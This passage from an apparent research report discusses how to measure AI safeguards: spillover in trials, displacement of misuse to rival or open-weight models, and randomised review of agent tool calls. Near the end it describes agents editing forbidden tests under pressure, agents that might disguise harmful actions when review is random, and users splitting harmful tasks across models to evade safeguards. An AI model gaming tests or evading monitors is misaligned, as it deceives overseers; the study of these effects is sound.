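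The other place was outside the trial. The researchers picked 400 accounts that had never been eligible for the video but had received at least 37% of their reposts from participants. By chance, some of these accounts had a larger treated audience than others. Participants reposted 2.9% less of an account's hate for each extra percentage point of treated audience. People outside the trial reposted 2.1% less, although this estimate was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.075). Accounts with larger treated audiences also lost more of the people who used to repost their hate, including people outside the trial, and both of these results were significant.

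From these slopes, the researchers calculate that the campaign cut reposts of the 400 accounts' hate by about 53%. This estimate is much less certain than the others because it depends on the relationship staying linear down to accounts with no treated audience. It is also surprisingly large, since an account would lose only 1.5% of its reposts if a quarter of its audience reposted 6% less. Nearly all of the 53% would have to come from some amplifying process, and the researchers suggest that X's ranking system showed accounts to fewer people once they received fewer reposts. The effect was concentrated among the less active accounts, which fits that explanation, but nobody observed the ranking system doing this.

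The trial measured only posts and reposts, so it provides no estimate of the effect on ethnic violence. It shows that researchers can measure effects on people who were never treated, if they choose those people in advance and know what share of each person's audience was treated. This was possible on X because reposts are public, but a chatbot developer would seldom know who reads what its users write.

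### When both arms train on the same data

Shared training data causes an error that Brennan and colleagues call symbiosis bias, and they present evidence of it from a large recommender system. The company running the system randomly chose countries in which to promote recently published content. People in the other countries also began to consume more new content, especially where their tastes overlapped with those of people in the treated countries. The system probably learned from treated users which new items were appealing and then recommended them everywhere. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of countries before and during the test is not fully rigorous.

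A fraud classifier could have the same problem. In an invented example, the old version catches 60% of scams and a new one catches 80%. Reviewers confirm the scams that either version finds, and the company retrains both versions on all of them. The old version learns from scams that only the new one caught and improves to 75%, while the new one stays at 80%. The test then shows a gain of 5 percentage points instead of 20.

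*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on video recommendations, argues that the bias was limited because only 10% of users were treated and they supplied little of the training data. A small treatment arm protects the control model from contamination, but the treatment model is then trained mostly on the control arm's data, so the test may not show how it would perform after a full rollout.

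Sharing data usually shrinks the measured difference, but Li and colleagues prove that it can also reverse its sign. They study bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results. A greedy algorithm, which always picks whatever has worked best so far, may settle on a bad option and never discover a better one. If it shares data with an algorithm that tries alternatives, it learns from those trials without bearing the losses from them. Over T rounds, the greedy algorithm's loss grows in proportion to T when it runs alone, yet in the shared test it beats the other algorithm by an amount that grows with the logarithm of T.

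A similar problem can arise in fraud review. One version of a classifier might send reviewers only the conversations it flags as suspicious, while another also sends a random sample, which takes more of their time but reveals new kinds of fraud. Used alone, the first might catch 50% of scams and the second 70%. If both train on all the labels, the first could reach 75%, because it learns from the random sample while its own reviewers spend all their time on likely cases. The company would then launch the first version and stop the random reviews, and the catch rate would fall back to 50%.

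Li and colleagues propose a check for this. The company increases the apparent winner's share of traffic in steps and watches the average result across both arms. If the average gets worse as that share grows, the apparent winner is probably the wrong choice.

Keeping the arms' data separate leaves both models with less data to train on, especially the one in the smaller arm. A model with 1% of users would train on about a ninety-ninth as much data as the model with the other 99%, and could perform worse for that reason alone. Brennan and colleagues describe a remedy in which the company compares two small arms of equal size and excludes all other users from the analysis. Both models are still weaker than they would be at full scale. The company could instead stop retraining during the test, but then it wouldn't learn how the versions compare once they are retrained on user data.

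*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tests a compromise in online advertising. The treatment model trains on its own arm's data, and on the control arm's data only where both models would have made similar decisions about which advertisement to show and how much to bid. In a live test, models trained this way stayed closer to the results of an interference-free model than models trained on all the data or only on their own arm's data. The best filter setting varied with the circumstances. A fraud team could copy the idea by sharing only conversations that both classifiers would have flagged, but each classifier would then have to learn about new kinds of scam from its own arm's data, because those are where the two are most likely to disagree.

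## Misuse that moves to other accounts and other models

A fraud classifier that catches 80% of scams may prevent far fewer, because fraudsters notice when it stops them. When a chatbot refuses a request, the user can open another account, switch to a rival's model or go back to tools that don't use AI. Criminologists call this displacement. It differs from spillover between ordinary users because the same person seeks the same help again, and the company may have a record of only the failed attempt.

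### Why a holdout can mislead

A holdout gives people intent on misuse a way around the safeguard. If the holdout covers 2% of accounts, an operation with 50 accounts has a 64% chance of having at least one in it.

Suppose that without the safeguard, a product would give 10,000 harmful replies a year, spread evenly over its accounts, so that 200 would go to the 2% of accounts in the holdout. The safeguard stops all 9,800 in the protected accounts, but the people behind 980 of them get the same help through holdout accounts. The holdout then receives 1,180 harmful replies. If the company assumes that the protected accounts would have received harmful replies at the same rate without the safeguard, it will conclude that the safeguard prevents 57,820 a year, almost six times the 10,000 that the whole product would have given without it.

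Randomising people would avoid this, but the company sees only accounts. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI had banned accounts linked to scammers in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) found an active trade in chatbot accounts on cybercrime forums, and requests for help in evading bans. The 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in half a year could therefore belong to far fewer people. A company can put all the accounts it links to one operator in the same arm, but it will miss some links.

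### Counting harm across every tool

For deliberate misuse, the estimand should be the change in harm across all the tools people could use. Let H_j(1) be the harm that people do with tool j when the company has the safeguard, and H_j(0) the harm they do with it otherwise. The net reduction is

sum over all tools j of [H_j(0) − H_j(1)]

An AI company's logs cover only its own product, so they miss misuse that moves to rival chatbots, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) or older aids such as ready-made hacking scripts.

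Suppose a safeguard blocks 1,000 harmful replies, each to a different user. If 70% of these users try elsewhere and half of those succeed, 350 get what they wanted and the net reduction is 650:

1,000 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) = 650

A company that reported 1,000 would overstate the effect by more than half. If it knew neither percentage, it could say only that the net reduction was between 0 and 1,000, even assuming nobody gets more help elsewhere than they were refused.

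The sum also treats help from any tool as equally harmful. If the alternatives are less capable and each success there does half as much harm, the net reduction is equivalent to 825 replies. If users end up with a tool or a community that makes each success three times as harmful, the 350 successes do as much harm as 1,050 of the original replies, and the safeguard has slightly increased the total harm. There is hardly any direct evidence on these quantities for AI products, but researchers have measured displacement in policing and on social media.

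### Crime around police patrols

Crime tends to concentrate on a small number of streets, and many police forces send extra patrols to these "hot spots". Research suggests that this is more likely to reduce crime in nearby areas than to push it there, as critics have long feared. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 65 studies and found a small average reduction in crime at the targeted places. Of the 40 tests that looked for displacement, 29 pointed towards less crime in the surrounding area and 11 towards more, with only one finding a statistically significant increase. *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (2026), a reprint of a study designed to measure displacement, also concludes that benefits are most likely to spread to nearby areas. Offenders may not know where the extra patrols end, or may not bother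 to go elsewhere.

The largest experiment had less encouraging results. In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) worked with the city of Bogotá to randomise 1,919 street segments. For eight months, police increased their patrol time on 756 of them from 92 to 169 minutes a day, and some segments received better lighting and cleaning. The researchers also tracked crime on 77,848 other segments within 250 metres.

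They estimated that the treated streets had about 100 fewer crimes, but that the city as a whole had about 800 more, an increase of 2%. The interval for the citywide figure included zero, so this is weak evidence that the programme increased crime, but much stronger evidence against a large reduction. In the final version, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) ruled out a total fall of more than 2%.

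The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. About 900 displaced crimes over nearly 80,000 streets is roughly one extra crime for every 90 streets. Most earlier studies had fewer than 30 hot spots per arm and checked only the nearest blocks, so they could easily have missed an increase that small on each street. Braga and colleagues acknowledge that some displaced crime will always fall outside the places and types of crime that researchers examine. The more recent *Hot Spots, Patrolling Intensity, and Robberies* (Cabrera, Cid and Veneri, 2026) reports that in Montevideo, Uruguay, police presence rose by 48% in newly targeted areas and robberies fell by 23%, with no detectable increase in adjacent areas. But the authorities chose the areas, and the comparison would not detect robbers who moved across the city.

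The Bogotá results also suggest that some kinds of offender are more likely to move than others. Property crimes rose by an estimated 990 while violent crimes fell by 177. The difference between these changes was statistically significant, although neither change was significant on its own. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief deterred from one street still wants money and tries another, while a fight prevented tonight may never happen. If AI misuse follows the same pattern, a filter will do more to stop a teenager who wants a fake nude picture on impulse than a gang that sells such pictures. Displacement may also be more common with AI than with street crime, because opening a rival chatbot is quicker than walking to another street.

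### Banned communities

Social platforms have banned whole communities, some of which then set up their own websites. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two from Reddit: r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. It compared activity in the 120 days before Reddit acted with activity on the new sites in the 120 days after, allowing for existing trends.

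Daily posts fell by about 55% on the Trump forum and 73% on the incel forum, and both attracted fewer newcomers. Toxicity did not change significantly on the incel forum. On the Trump forum, the share of posts that a classifier rated as toxic rose by 42% among posts that mentioned the community's favourite targets. If that share rose by the same proportion across all the forum's posts, the number of toxic posts still fell by about a third (0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64). This calculation gives every toxic post equal weight, so it would understate the remaining harm if the smaller, angrier community was more likely to organise harassment or violence.

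The remaining members posted more often per person. To test whether the ban had energised them, the researchers matched usernames across Reddit and the new sites. The matched users had been unusually active on Reddit and posted less after they moved, so the average was higher because more active users were more likely to move. But the matches covered only about 20% of users on one new site and 13% on the other, and people who changed their usernames may have behaved differently.

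Researchers who follow a community to only one new site also miss members who went elsewhere. *The Great Ban* (2024) cites earlier research in which a large share of users moved to other Reddit forums and doubled their posting. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) collects results from many bans. Some bans reduced activity and toxicity on the original platform, but users who moved to Gab, a site with looser rules, became more toxic. When the Reddit alternative Voat shut down, about half of its users who followed the QAnon conspiracy theory moved to another site. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) found that communities on Voat were generally much more toxic than the banned Reddit forums they replaced.

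Displacement also depends on whether users have somewhere else to go. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) reports that Voat was tiny when Reddit banned a forum for mocking fat people in 2015, but already had several QAnon communities when Reddit banned QAnon in 2018. Estimates of displacement from AI products can therefore go out of date, because users blocked by a safeguard may have many good alternatives now even if they had few last year.

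### Attack services that reopened

Studies of police action against DDoS-for-hire websites come closer to the right estimand. These sites charge a few dollars to knock a victim's website or home connection offline by flooding it with traffic. Researchers can count attacks in global network records no matter which site the customer paid, so the count still includes attacks by customers who switch sites.

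In December 2022, police in several countries took down about half of the working sites. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that over half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day. Some operators seem to prepare for seizures. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) describes a site seized in an earlier operation that reappeared at an address registered six months before. The sites that returned in 2022 had 80–90% fewer visitors, but the number of attacks worldwide fell by only 20–40%. The overall effect lasted at most about six weeks, and a second round of seizures in May 2023 had little effect on attacks. Measuring only visits to the seized sites would have greatly overstated the operation's success.

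### What is known about AI misuse

Hughes and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on whether people refused by one AI system succeed with another. They searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. From late 2024, users complained that ways around the safeguards on mainstream chatbots were becoming harder to find and soon stopped working. Some turned to running open-weight models on their own computers, but these models were slower and generally much less useful. In terms of the sum above, many people tried elsewhere but few succeeded. The researchers call this compelling evidence that safeguards make it harder for novices to use AI for cybercrime at scale.

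Forum posts are an imperfect record, because people who succeed may keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that sellers of criminal tools would have a strong incentive to advertise a method that worked. Their evidence also concerns low-level offenders, not governments or organised gangs, and most of it predates 2026. Open-weight models have improved greatly since then, so more of the people who switch to them may now succeed.

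The study also found that beginners got little use out of AI coding tools and relied on scripts that others had already written. If a blocked user can do the same damage with an existing script, the safeguard prevents no harm, even if the user never tries another model.

A developer can't close a user's account or watch for misuse when an open-weight model runs on the user's own computer. Safeguards on a company's own service therefore matter most for tasks that no downloadable model does well. Users can also split a harmful task among different models, and each company may then see only an ordinary question. The Frontier Model Forum notes that models may comply with the parts of a request they would refuse as a whole. None of the companies would record a harmful reply, so tests and logs for one model can't show how much harm the combination allows.

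Developers also publish threat reports on the accounts they ban. These reports document misuse in detail but give only weak evidence that bans reduce it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes one influence operation from Russia and one from Iran. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian group mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the group create campaign material with its models. The ban may therefore have slowed the group's internal reporting without reducing its propaganda.

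OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how AI-written social media posts led investigators to a much broader operation, which included a website of copied academic work. Banning accounts doesn't remove such a website, and the campaign seems to have reached only small audiences. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* covers accounts, probably from China, that generated comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. People can write such comments without AI, so the effect of banning these accounts depends on how much faster ChatGPT had made the work. To estimate that effect, OpenAI would need to know what the operators did after the ban.

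### The data that would measure displacement

Companies could learn more by sharing signals about banned accounts, in a form that doesn't reveal ordinary users' identities. When one company bans an operator, the others could check whether the same operator appears on their products over the next few months and whether it gets harmful help there.

Companies would need a comparison group to measure how many operators move to a rival product because of a ban, since many operators already use several products. For low-severity abuse such as spam, a company could delay a random half of its bans by a week. If 65% of the banned operators became active on a rival product that week, compared with 30% of those still waiting for a ban, the bans caused the 35-percentage-point difference.

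Missed links would make displacement look smaller than it is. If the companies could recognise only 40% of the people who moved from their shared signals, they would observe 28% of blocked users trying elsewhere instead of 70%, and would estimate a net reduction of 860 instead of 650. False links could cause someone whom one company banned by mistake to lose access to every major chatbot.

Incident reports from banks, police and victims would cover harm from every tool, as the records of DDoS attacks do. OpenAI already shares information on some cases with the authorities, and the Frontier Model Forum lists reporting and early-warning systems among the ways developers can help others defend themselves. To be useful for measuring effects, the reports would need to use common definitions and record dates and the tools the offender used. Even then, the effect of one company's safeguard would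 be hard to detect. If the company's product was involved in 5% of fraud and the safeguard prevented 65% of that, total fraud would fall by about 3%, which ordinary fluctuation could hide.

Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking prices as well. If sellers of fake nude images charge more after developers tighten their safeguards, the images have probably become harder to make. Higher demand would also raise the price, so researchers would need to know whether sales had fallen.

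### Why delay and cost can still reduce harm

A safeguard can be worthwhile even if some misuse moves elsewhere. Many of the schemes that Hughes and colleagues describe earn very little per victim and are profitable only at scale. Someone who makes $300 a week from a scam may give up if replacing banned accounts costs $350, even though another tool is available.

A temporary effect also has some value. If the DDoS seizures cut attacks by 30% for six weeks, they prevented about 3.5% of a year's attacks. Blattman and colleagues report that drunk drivers took other routes during an experiment with drink-driving checkpoints in India. Yet night-time accidents still fell by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%, according to Braga and colleagues.

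Some interventions may reduce people's desire to misuse any tool. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for DDoS services that the attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues recount that attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds, but the effect disappeared soon after they stopped. A chatbot that explains the legal risk when it refuses a request might discourage some users from trying another product, but that would need its own test.

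The argument is weaker for determined, well-funded attackers. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 blocked replies would have gone to such attackers, and each would have done 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one. If all 10 attackers succeed elsewhere, along with 340 of the other users, the number of successes still falls by 65%, but total harm falls by only a third. Delaying these attackers helps if defenders can use the time, for example to fix a software flaw before anyone exploits it.

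## Randomising an intervention at each decision point

A holdout assigns each user to one version of a product for months. A company can instead randomise whether a safeguard is applied each time it could be. A crisis classifier may flag the same user many times, and an AI agent may propose dozens of commands in one run, so one user or one run can supply many comparisons. Health researchers developed this design, the micro-randomised trial, for phone apps that prompt people during the day.

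Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, explain this design with HeartSteps, an app for people who are not very active. Five times a day for 42 days, the app had a 60% chance of suggesting a short walk or stretch. A wristband counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. The app never sent a suggestion to someone who was driving or already walking, and the researchers left those moments out of the comparison.

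With the crisis feature, the company could randomise each time the classifier flags a message, showing the helpline number either immediately or after the model has asked a question. It could then check whether the user opens the helpline's page within an hour. Suppose each user triggers ten flags, and the outcomes of any two flags for the same user have a correlation of 0.3. If the company randomised each user only once, all ten outcomes would fall in the same arm, and the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Randomising at every flag spreads each user's outcomes over both arms, so the company needs about a quarter as many users. The number of users needed falls by almost nothing when the outcome is a suicide attempt, because few users make even one and the trial still has to collect the same number of cases.

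### Whether to step in now

The trial estimates what happens if the app departs from its usual lottery at one moment. If Y is the outcome just after decision t, this excursion effect is

E[Y(past assignments, 1) − Y(past assignments, 0)]

where the past assignments are whatever the lottery produced. The answer therefore depends on the lottery. Qian and colleagues compare an app that sends a prompt every other day with one that sends four a day. People may learn to ignore the second app, and one more prompt would then do nothing. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) treats this dependence as useful, because the sign of the effect indicates whether to intervene more or less often than the trial did. But an effect measured when users approve half of an agent's actions may not hold when they have to approve all of them.

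These trials usually measure outcomes within hours. In *Personalizing digital mental health*, an app randomly assigned people each day for 60 days to receive one of six kinds of supportive text message or no message, and asked them to rate their mood three hours later. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing between trial designs, recommends micro-randomisation for such short-term outcomes and other designs for outcomes measured months later.

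A good short-term result may not last; for example, someone who takes a suggested walk may walk less in the evening. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, estimated how a single HeartSteps suggestion in the first five weeks affected average daily steps in the sixth. The estimate was 69 extra steps, with a 95% confidence interval from −107 to 245. The 37 participants received about 84 suggestions each in those five weeks. If the effects simply added up, the total would be more than 5,000 extra steps a day, which is hard to believe. The estimate is very noisy, and repeated prompts can weaken one another.

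Few micro-randomised trials have tested AI systems on real people. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 psychotherapy students who practised on simulated patients. After each of 171 practice conversations, the tool randomly assigned one of four review activities. On a seven-point scale, students rated AI feedback combined with reflection on individual replies 1.29 points higher than general reflection without feedback (interval 0.29 to 2.29). But they asked fewer strong questions in the conversation after that activity, according to an automated measure. Students rated only 91 of the 171 practices, so if the activity affected who gave a rating, the comparison of ratings is no longer fully randomised.

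### Reviewing an agent's tool calls

Sawarni and colleagues apply the design to AI agents that act through tool calls, such as a command to cancel an order. Each time the agent proposes a call, their system freezes the proposal and randomly assigns it, with equal probability, to run directly or to be reviewed first by a second model. Because the assignment comes after the proposal, the agent can't hold back a bad call until it knows the call won't be reviewed.

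They record everything visible before the draw as the history

H_t = (X, L₁, A₁, …, A_{t−1}, L_t)

where X is the task, each L is the new information at a decision, including the proposed call, and each A is 1 if the system assigned a review and 0 if it didn't. The outcome Y comes at the end of the run, for example whether the agent completed the task. The effect of intervening once, at history h, is

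b(h; π) = E[Y_t(1; π) − Y_t(0; π) | H_t = h]

Here π is the rule that decides all later reviews. It is needed because a review now may add little if another would catch the same mistake two steps later.

Sawarni and colleagues estimate three quantities. The first is the effect of a single review when later reviews remain random, and the second is its effect when no later call is reviewed. The third is the policy gain, the difference in average outcome between following a review rule throughout the run and never reviewing.

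A hypothetical agent shows how far these can diverge. It makes three calls per run and succeeds in 60% of runs without review. In one version, reviewing any one call raises the success rate to 80%, and further reviews add nothing. In the other, the success rate rises to 80% only if all three calls are reviewed.

| Effect on success, in percentage points | Any one review is enough | All three are needed |
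|---|---|---|
| One review, later reviews random | 5 | 5 |
| One review, no later reviews | 11.7 | 1.7 |
| Reviewing every call instead of none | 20 | 20 |

The two single-review rows are averages over the three calls, in runs where the lottery decided the earlier reviews. The three single-review effects add up to 15 points in both versions if later reviews are random, and to 35 in one version and 5 in the other if there are no later reviews. None of these sums equals the true gain of 20. Reviews in a real run can also change which calls the agent makes next and how many, so a new policy can lead to decisions the old one never reached.

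### Weighting and g-estimation

For a single review with later reviews left random, Sawarni and colleagues combine a prediction with a correction. A model trained on other runs predicts the outcome with a review (m₁) and without one (m₀). If e is the probability of a review, each decision gets the score

m₁ − m₀ + (A / e)(Y − m₁) − ((1 − A) / (1 − e))(Y − m₀)

and the average score estimates the effect. Suppose the model predicts 70% success with a review and 60% without, but the true rate with a review is 80%. With e = 0.5, reviewed decisions score 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3 on average and the others score 0.1. The overall average is 0.2, which is the true effect even though the prediction was wrong. This works because the researchers ran the lottery and know e exactly. Better predictions only make the estimate more precise.

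The other two quantities are harder to estimate because few runs follow the rule of interest by chance. With ten decisions per run, only 1 run in 1,024 would have no reviews. Sawarni and colleagues therefore use g-estimation. They assume that the effect of one review is a weighted sum of recorded features, such as the proposed tool and any earlier errors. They then adjust each run's outcome for later review decisions that differed from the rule, and subtract the effect of the current review. They choose the weights that make the adjusted outcome unrelated to the lottery. When a run moves through stages in order, they can start with the last stage and work backwards.

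The value of a rule π is then the average over runs of

Y + sum over t of [π(H_t) − A_t] × b(H_t; π)

where π(H_t) is 1 if the rule would review that call. In the version of the invented agent where one review is enough, an eighth of the runs get no review by chance, so average success is 77.5%. To find the value of reviewing every call, the formula adds 20 points to those runs at the third call, the last chance for a review to help. The average rises to the correct 80%.

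The weakness of this approach is that it assumes a particular form for the effect. If reviews interact in a way that the chosen features miss, the estimate can be wrong and its confidence interval misleading, even if the researchers randomised carefully.

### Where review helped

Sawarni and colleagues ran each agent 2,280 times with simulated customers in τ-bench Retail, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The agents used two small models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. The reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, could approve a call, replace it or ask the customer a question.

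For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls raised task success, whether the calls looked up information or changed the database. The evidence of a benefit was clear for cancelling orders and changing items but inconclusive for changing payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing information lookups had an average effect close to zero, but reviewing lookups of account details helped.

The researchers also checked g-estimation against direct tests of nine rules, each of which reviews one kind of call. They ran GPT-5 nano 456 times under each rule. Both estimates were positive for all nine rules, and the direct estimate fell within the g-estimate's interval for eight of them. This is good evidence that the assumed form was adequate for this agent and these simple rules. The direct tests took 4,104 runs for just these nine rules, whereas the 2,280 randomised runs can also be used to evaluate untested rules.

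ToolSandbox simulates a phone with contacts, messages and reminders, and scores how closely the agent meets each task's requirements. Across 3,096 runs with GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls for time and calculations raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing calls to a tool that builds a timestamp from a date and time raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 groups of calls, so two or three intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance even if review had no effect. They recommend testing promising groups in a new trial with the comparisons fixed in advance.

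In both benchmarks, the reviewer was a newer model with a high reasoning setting, while the agent, GPT-5 nano, ran with minimal reasoning. Part of the benefit may come from the reviewer's greater capability, so the benefit could shrink with an equally capable agent.

### When stepping in does harm

Sawarni and colleagues note that review can also lower performance at some decisions. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured how large this drop can be. They trained a small model, the critic, to predict whether an agent's run would fail. It rated a failing example as more likely to fail than a successful one about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

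On a set of difficult questions, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38.5% under the least damaging version of the intervention. Another agent's rate didn't change under the version that worked best for it. On a simulated household task where a third agent succeeded only 5.8% of the time, warnings raised success by 2.8 percentage points.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference with a simple formula. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails alone, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils. The change in success is

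p × r − (1 − p) × d

In a pilot of 50 household tasks, the agent failed about 89% of tasks without intervention (p). Intervening rescued about 12% of those failures (r) but disrupted about 56% of the tasks that would have succeeded (d), which gives a gain of 4.5 points in the success rate. If the agent had failed only half its tasks, the same r and d would give a loss of 22 points. This can happen even with an accurate critic if the agent copes badly with interruptions.

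Because an agent can act differently each time it attempts a task, some of the rescues and spoiled successes would have occurred without a critic. This inflates r and d but not the net change. Vasudev and colleagues compared whole runs with and without the critic, so their results can't show which interruptions caused failures, but randomising whether each interruption happens could.

Sawarni and colleagues' third experiment tested when an agent is easiest to persuade to break a rule. In ImpossibleBench, a coding agent must not edit the tests that its program has to pass, and some of those tests contradict each other. After each of the first five failed submissions, the agent received at random either a neutral note or one encouraging it to break the rule. The agent used Qwen3.5 Flash, and the analysis covered 1,218 runs.

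| When the agent received the bad advice | Increase in rule violations, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failure | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth failure, with one attempt left | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| When fewer than 50% of tests passed | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| When at least 80% of tests passed, but not all | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

The contrast between low and high progress is fairly convincing. The evidence that advice does more damage after the fifth failure is weaker, because the intervals overlap and runs with that many failures probably involve harder problems. A developer with limited review capacity could still start by checking agents that have nearly finished.

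### Rewriting one message

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues had an AI model play users with vulnerabilities such as depression or psychosis and try to draw unsafe replies from nine chatbots. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Across 810 conversations, scores tended to rise as a conversation went on.

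The researchers then found the first reply in a conversation that scored 7 or more and continued the conversation twice from that point. One branch kept the reply, and the other replaced it with a safer version. In 482 conversations compared this way, the rewrite lowered the concern score of the chatbot's later replies by an estimated 0.41 points over the next five turns. The gap did not narrow significantly in that time.

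The researchers ran both branches instead of choosing one at random, so this was not a micro-randomised trial. Running both is possible only because a simulated user can be rerun from the same point. The design is strong for showing that one message affects what the chatbot writes later. But 0.41 points is a small change on a ten-point scale, and five turns are too few to show whether a user would be better off the next day.

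The simulated users also had instructions to keep provoking unsafe replies. A real person might calm down after a safer message, which would make the effect larger, or leave, which would end the conversation. The same AI model played the users, wrote the safer replies and scored the later turns, so its biases may have influenced the result. In a separate check, clinicians' ratings correlated only 0.49 with the AI judge's, though this was slightly higher than the correlation between two clinicians (0.41).

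To repeat the experiment with real users, a company would have to send some of them a reply it had already rated as dangerous. It could instead randomise which replies with middling scores get rewritten, where clinicians disagree about whether a rewrite would help. This would leave the effect of rewriting the most dangerous replies unknown, just as the HeartSteps trial never tested prompts on people who were driving.

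### What happens outside the run

The agent experiments used simulated customers and phones, and Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may respond differently to review. The experiments also could only measure outcomes that appeared before the run ended. If an agent completes a task but deletes a backup that someone needs three months later, the benchmark records a success. Measuring harms that build up slowly still requires a long-run holdout.

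The method also assumes that reviews in one run don't affect other runs. Benchmark runs each start from a clean copy of the environment, but real agents may share a database, and human reviewers divide their time between runs. If half of all calls go to the same team, a call in one run can delay the review of a more dangerous call in another.

Agents may also behave differently once they learn that review is random. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action in 3% of calls when there are no reviews, but in only 1% when it expects a review half the time. If review stops 80% of attempts, the trial will measure harm in 1% of unreviewed calls and 0.2% of reviewed ones, a difference of 0.8 percentage points. But the programme has cut harm by 2.4 points, from 3% with no reviews to an average of 0.6%. The trial misses most of this benefit because expecting review makes the agent more careful in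 both groups. If the agent instead learned to disguise harmful actions, the trial could miss that damage for the same reason.

To measure such effects, a company has to randomise the review rule itself. Qian and colleagues recommend this for comparing two complete strategies. In BariFit, a weight-loss programme, researchers randomly assigned each participant once to a method of setting step goals, but randomised reminders every day. A company could likewise randomly assign whole runs to review rates of 0%, 10% or 50% and tell the agent which rate applies. But if the agent learned during training how often to expect review, every run of that model would share that expectation. The company would then have to train separate copies under different rates to measure the expectation's effect.

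## Outside experiments and natural experiments

Only the company that controls a product can randomise which agent actions get a review or which users see a helpline, and it may not have run such an experiment or may keep the results private. Outside researchers can still recruit their own participants and change what those participants see on their screens. They can also look for a natural experiment, a change that no researcher randomised but that creates comparable groups or periods.

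### Hiding toxic posts without the platform's help

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that hides toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. They recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, and recorded their activity for two weeks. The extension then hid toxic text from a randomly chosen treatment group for six weeks, starting without notice. It hid any text that, by a classifier's estimate, more than three in ten readers would find toxic. This removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies in the treatment group's browsers and cut the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%.

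The treatment group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (about 9%) and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites where the extension hid nothing. Their posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, although the extension did not change what they wrote.

Participants' total exposure to toxicity fell by less than the 73%, because the extension worked only in desktop browsers, where they reported spending 61% of their Twitter time and 56% of their Facebook time. If the posts on their phones were as toxic as those on desktop before filtering, their total exposure on the two platforms fell by a little over 40%, before counting the extra time they spent on unfiltered sites.

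A fall in exposure is also only a surrogate for a fall in harm. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) measured anxiety and depression, which are closer to harm, by giving standard questionnaires to 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit in a six-week experiment with similar filtering. Some people in the control group saw an ordinary feed. For others, the extension hid the same share of posts at random, which separates the effect of removing toxic posts from the effect of showing fewer posts.

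Filtering worsened people's symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations (95% interval about 0.05 to 0.25). Compared with random hiding alone, the difference was 0.20 standard deviations. Symptoms were still elevated twelve weeks after the start. This is an example of the surrogate paradox in a real trial, because exposure to toxic content fell while readers' mental health worsened.

The researchers think this happened because toxic posts often come from people the reader knows, so hiding them also hides what friends are talking about. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and the effect on symptoms was close to zero among people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics more than around friends. This explanation is plausible, but comparisons between subgroups of 664 people are imprecise.

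The share of participants with at least moderate symptoms on either questionnaire rose by 12 percentage points, which looks too large. If symptoms followed a bell curve, shifting everyone by 0.15 standard deviations would push at most 6% of people over any one cutoff. The filter may have affected people near the cutoffs more than others, or chance may have inflated the figure.

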